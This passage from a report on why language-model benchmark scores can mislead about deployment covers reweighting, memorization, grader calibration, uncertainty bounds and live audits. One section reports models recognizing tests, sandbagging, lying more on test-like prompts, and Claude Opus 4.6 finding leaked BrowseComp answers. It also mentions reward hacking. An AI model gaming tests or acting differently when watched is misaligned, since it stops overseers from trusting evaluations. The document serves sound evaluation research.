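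Such results depend heavily on the probabilities chosen. Sha and Zhao's 38% comes from treating all weightings as equally likely. When they drew weights closer to equal, the leader changed in only 12% of cases, and with more extreme weights it changed in 63%. Two of the leaderboard's six benchmarks rank models almost identically (correlation 0.96), so weighting all six equally counts nearly the same ability twice. Probabilities over task mixes are most useful when they come from evidence, such as how task mixes vary among existing customers.

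For a public benchmark, the best solution is to publish the score and the number of tests for each stratum and let users supply their own weights. The same table then works even for users whose needs the publisher did not foresee. Jung and colleagues built an interactive version for LMArena, in which users choose categories of prompts, weight them and see the ranking change. They tried it with ten people who had experience developing or evaluating AI models. One disregarded a model's 100% win rate in a category because it was based on so few votes. Another added related categories to get a larger sample. A publisher can make such judgments easier by showing an error bar for every stratum and for the weighted total.

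Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow goals or their organization's biases. A company could also try many weightings and advertise the one that ranks its own model first. Buyers can protect themselves by setting their weights before they look at the results, preferably based on a count of their own tasks.

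## Which gaps between test and deployment can no choice of prompts close?

Scores for each stratum let users supply their own mix of tasks, but only if the model does as well on those tasks in use as it did in the test. Under concept shift it doesn't, because m(x) itself differs. Write m_T(x) for the success rate in the test and m_D(x) for the rate in deployment. Then

deployment score = Σ Q(x) m_T(x) + Σ Q(x) [m_D(x) − m_T(x)].

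Weighting, matched designs and minimax designs all improve the estimate of the first sum. The second sum depends on m_D, and test scores contain no information about m_D. In the earlier example of concept shift, where success falls by 20 points on short tasks and 10 on long ones, the second sum is 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.13, so even a perfect estimate of the first sum overstates deployment success by 13 points.

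### Models that recognize a test

A language model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. It could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or look for the answer key. Both behaviors require evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model in several wordings which kind it was reading. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

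GPT-5.4 could recognize tests even when the tasks were realistic. On transcripts from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench, it almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the request, but it did so more than 89% of the time when asked about the request's origin. However, a model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not act on it.

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect on behavior using 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each scenario seven times in a more conversational style, and a classifier based on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 picked the version most like real use. Six models answered the original and rewritten prompts, and other models labeled each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal. The share of deceptive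 answers was 25 percentage points lower on average for the rewritten prompts, with drops ranging from 3 points for the smallest model to 39 for Llama 3.3.

The models therefore behaved worse on the test-like prompts, even though the paper's discussion calls benchmark scores optimistic. The rewriting also changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumors about a rival and must reply to a colleague. In the rewritten version, a user with the same aim asks the model what to say. A model might lie in character but refuse to help a real user lie, without detecting a test. Only 26% of the rewritten prompts met the classifier's threshold for real use, up from 15% before rewriting, so the change of task probably explains much of the effect.

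Other evidence on behavior is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that, across 37 open-weight models, detecting a test and acting on it vary independently. A high detection score therefore doesn't show how far off a benchmark score is.

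A model may also recognize a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of each of six open-weight models to partly separate test prompts from chat prompts. Yet about 94% or more of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions a test during evaluations and in live traffic. A higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they look artificial, but the report warns that the absence of such remarks doesn't prove the model is unaware.

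A model's awareness that it is being tested has already affected a capability test, though only slightly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and obtained the answers. Anthropic, the model's developer, later flagged 11 more problems that, in one setup, the model had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic reran them without the leaked answers, the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

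Prompts from real use can narrow this gap. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with a new model, its estimated test awareness was much closer to the estimate for live traffic than it was in traditional evaluations. Evaluators can measure part of the remaining effect by running each task twice with the same instructions, tools and grading, once with the usual benchmark formatting and once made to look like ordinary work. If the two versions give different results on 10% of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 1.4 percentage points.

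### Memorized test items

A model that saw a benchmark's answers in training can pass items without the skill that evaluators want to measure. If it has memorized a share c of the items and passes all of those, its success rate on tasks of kind x rises from m(x) to

m(x) + c(1 − m(x)).

Memorization inflates scores most where the model is weakest, so weighting toward hard tasks magnifies the error. If the invented model has memorized 20% of the items of each kind, its plain test score rises from 80% to 84%, and its reweighted score from 55% to 64%.

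In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks when evaluators can score a model accurately on data that its developer may also have used. The evaluators have n random examples with correct answers, and see only the model's answers to those examples. They assume nothing about how the developer trained the model.

Suppose two models answer all n test examples correctly, but on every other input one is always right and the other is always wrong. Any formula based only on the n answers, however it weights them, must give both models the same score. If the test examples account for 10% of real use, the models' true scores are 100% and 10%, so the estimate is at least 45 points off for one of them.

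Talwar proves that accurate scoring in this setting is possible if and only if a limited number of distinct inputs make up nearly all of the use. A transit agency's chatbot might meet this condition, since many riders ask what a monthly pass costs. Evaluators should keep that question in the test even if the answer is widely available online, because a memorized answer is just as useful to riders.

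Even then, the guarantee can require a lot of data. Suppose a system sorts queries into two classes, and only 100 different queries ever occur. Talwar's bound requires about 76,000 examples to guarantee an accuracy estimate within 15 points with 95% confidence. With fresh examples, which the developer could not have used, a standard bound requires only 82. Talwar also proves that, in the worst case, the number of examples must grow with the number of distinct inputs.

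Asking the model more questions can help when a known rule connects the correct answers. For example, suppose the task is to say whether certain positions in a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s. An evaluator can pick a random string r and flip the digits of the test string x wherever r has a 1. The answers for r and for the flipped string together determine the answer for x. A model that has only memorized the answer for x will often get the other two wrong. Few real tasks have this structure, though Talwar sees some resemblance in shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions.

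These theorems allow for models that are arbitrarily bad outside the test, but real models are usually more consistent. Talwar notes that scores on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, still correlate with scores on the newer GSM1K. Image models did noticeably worse on newly collected pictures than on the original benchmarks, but their ranking hardly changed. An old benchmark can therefore be good enough for choosing between models even if it overstates how often each will succeed.

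### Tools, settings and users

A capability score depends on the tools, time limits and surrounding software as well as the model. On BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.73% in its best single-agent setup and 86.57% in a multi-agent setup. A company that uses the single-agent setup should expect the lower score on the same questions.

Small restrictions can matter more than this. Suppose a company's time limit cuts off a quarter of the long tasks the invented model would have completed. The model's success rate on long tasks falls from 40% to 30%, and its deployment score falls from 55% to 48%. Evaluators could include the time limit in x, but if every test ran without one, the test and deployment conditions would not overlap. Evaluators would need to run the tests in the deployed system or a close copy of it.

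Deployment is hard to copy closely when the model uses tools. An old conversation contains the results of the previous model's web searches, but the new model may search for something else, so the test environment must simulate the results. Williams and colleagues call the realism of these simulated results a central challenge. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch*, their worst forecast was for "Calculator Hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds unintended ways to score well in training.

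Users also affect the result. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses a preregistered medical experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants and ten scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group that used its usual resources. Some users left out important information, some models misread what users told them, and some users did not follow good advice.

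A benchmark that supplies all the relevant facts can't reveal failures that occur when users leave some out. Suppose a model gives the right advice in 90% of cases when it has all the facts and in 30% when it doesn't. If users provide all the facts 60% of the time, the model gives the right advice in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of conversations. Adding more cases with complete facts would only make the estimate of 90% more precise. To estimate the 66%, evaluators need real users, or simulated ones that leave out facts as often as real users do.

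### Graders that misjudge a new model

Even if success rates are the same in the test and in deployment, the grades may not be. An automatic grader can be accurate for one model and wrong for another on the same prompts. Landesberg and Narayan developed Causal Judge Evaluation partly to detect this. Their correction for a cheap AI grader, mentioned earlier, is a curve f(S), fitted to one model's answers, that converts the grader's score S into the expected reference grade.

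The curve may not suit another model. If the cheap grader favors long answers and the new model writes longer ones, f(S) will be too high. Writing Y for the reference grade, the error is

true average − estimated average = average of [Y − f(S)],

where the averages are over the new model's answers. Landesberg and Narayan recommend getting reference grades for 50 to 200 of those answers and testing whether the average difference is zero. If it isn't, evaluators should refit the curve or decline to report an absolute score.

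The main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap grader and GPT-5 for the reference grades. The curve was fitted to answers from Llama 3.3 70B. It passed the test for a second run of that model, for the same model with different instructions, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a setup designed to give unhelpful, confusing answers, which it overrated by 31 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate programming experiment, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 6.5 points. Because the main experiment treated GPT-5's grades as the truth, it doesn't show how well the curve would match human judgment.

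Checking a grader against a small set of reference grades can miss moderate errors. If the differences between the grader's scores and the reference grades have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 reference grades give an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about 6 points. Errors can also cancel out. A grader that is 7 points too generous on short tasks and 3 points too harsh on long ones is right on average for the deployment mix of 30% short and 70% long tasks, but 5 points too generous on average if 80% of the tasks are short. Evaluators should therefore check each kind of task separately if they plan to reweight the scores.

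A curve like f(S) can fail even if the grader treats good and bad answers exactly as before. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. On a test set where 80% of the answers are correct, 92% of the answers that it passes are correct, as are 36% of those that it fails. In deployment, only 55% of the answers are correct, and the grader passes 63% of them. An evaluator who applied the percentages from the test set would estimate the success rate as 0.63 × 0.92 + 0.37 × 0.36, or about 72%. Working from the grader's two pass rates instead gives the right answer:

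(0.63 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.55.

Landesberg and Narayan found the same problem in an experiment on pairs of answers. When they changed the balance of outcomes in the calibration data from about 50% to 30% or 70%, their method's estimates shifted by 14 points. Estimates from Lee and colleagues' correction, which is based on pass rates, stayed within one point. But without such a change, the correction's typical error was more than three times as large as their method's. The correction is safer when the success rate may have changed a lot, as long as the grader's pass rates for good and bad answers have not.

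### Does open-ended use have a distribution?

Weighting and matched designs assume that a deployment distribution Q exists and that evaluators can learn something about it. Mukundan and colleagues doubt that anyone can defend a choice of Q for open-ended conversation. They argue that writing down a probability for every possible input doesn't show that future inputs will follow those probabilities. Past conversations don't show this either, because what people type next depends on their own choices, the model's replies, the interface and the work they are doing. Without justified assumptions that connect the test to future use, a benchmark average guarantees nothing about that use. They make an exception for some bounded workflows, where a defensible distribution may exist.

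Evaluators can reply by limiting the claim to a stated population and period. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes its estimates of misbehavior, which are based on recent GPT-5.2 traffic, as reflecting a particular point in time. It also warns about changes in the traffic and in OpenAI's own systems. This reply works for claims about the past. If the population is every request that a company's staff sent in October, Q is just a list of those requests, and the process that produced them doesn't matter.

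Forecasts are more vulnerable to the objection. A forecast for November assumes that use changes slowly, which the company can check by comparing earlier months. If the company also switches to a new model, that model's replies will change what users type next, and the old logs don't contain those messages. Williams and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by having the new model write only one reply to each recorded conversation, so their method supports claims about single replies better than claims about whole conversations. The argument against a defensible Q is strongest for long conversations with a new model and weakest for routine tasks with a fixed format.

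### Allowing for an unknown gap

Evaluators who cannot measure the effect of concept shift can still put a limit on it. If success in deployment differs from success in the test by at most d on every kind of input, then

|Σ Q(x) [m_D(x) − m_T(x)]| ≤ d.

They should therefore widen the interval by d on each side. A test of 500 tasks in deployment proportions gives the invented model a 95% interval of about 51–59%. With d equal to 10 points, the interval becomes 41–69%. Adding more tasks would reduce the sampling error, but the interval would always be at least 20 points wide.

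Setting a separate limit for each kind of task can narrow the interval. Suppose the gap is at most 20 points on short tasks and 10 points on long ones. The limit on the overall gap is then 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 points, so the deployment score lies between 42% and 68%, before sampling error. A single limit of 20 points would give 35–75%. If evaluators are sure deployment can only be harder than the test, they need to extend the interval only downward.

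The best basis for d is a record of how far earlier models' results in use differed from predictions. Without such a record, evaluators should be cautious about choosing a small d. METR found a 24-point gap between automated tests and maintainers' decisions, so a d of 5 points would be hard to defend for a coding benchmark with automated tests.

Evaluators can also work backwards from the decision. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether an action would be justified across the whole range of possible values. If the company needs a success rate of at least 45%, the lower end of the original interval is about 6 points above that, so the company only has to judge whether a gap larger than 6 points is plausible.

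### Auditing real use

The only way to measure the gap directly is to grade a random sample of real use. Talwar restates a standard result that such a sample gives an accurate estimate for any model and any distribution of inputs, as long as the examples are fresh. The estimate is therefore accurate even if the model memorized the benchmark or recognized the earlier tests.

To detect a difference of Δ from a predicted success rate p, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the audit needs about

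n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p)/Δ²

graded cases. For a 5-point difference from the predicted 0.55, that is 7.84 × 0.2475/0.0025, or about 780. The 13-point gap in the invented example would take only about 115.

The formula assumes the prediction is exact, but a prediction based on 500 tests has a standard error of 2.0 points. Detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power requires a combined standard error of at most 1.8 points. The prediction's error alone exceeds that limit, so no audit would be large enough. If the prediction came from 2,000 tests, the audit would need about 1,120 cases.

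Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of expert grades needed. An automatic grader scores all the requests, and experts grade a random sample to correct the estimate from those scores. If the automatic scores explain half of the variation in the expert grades, the number of expert grades needed falls from 780 to about 390. The correction doesn't depend on an old calibration because it uses grades from the same period and the same model.

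The sample must be random, because conversations that users rate or complain about don't represent ordinary use, though they are useful for finding problems. It should also include conversations that users abandoned, because many of them may be failures. Experts should judge whether the user got a usable result, even if the original benchmark had a narrower standard.

If the audit finds a gap, the company can look for the cause by running the same requests in the original test environment, with the same experts grading the results. Suppose the invented model succeeds on 42% of the requests in live use. If it succeeds on 55% in the test environment, the company should look at differences in tools, time limits and how users interact with the model. If it still succeeds on only 42%, the benchmark's tasks were probably easier than real tasks of the same length, its grading was too lenient, or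 the model had memorized some of the answers.
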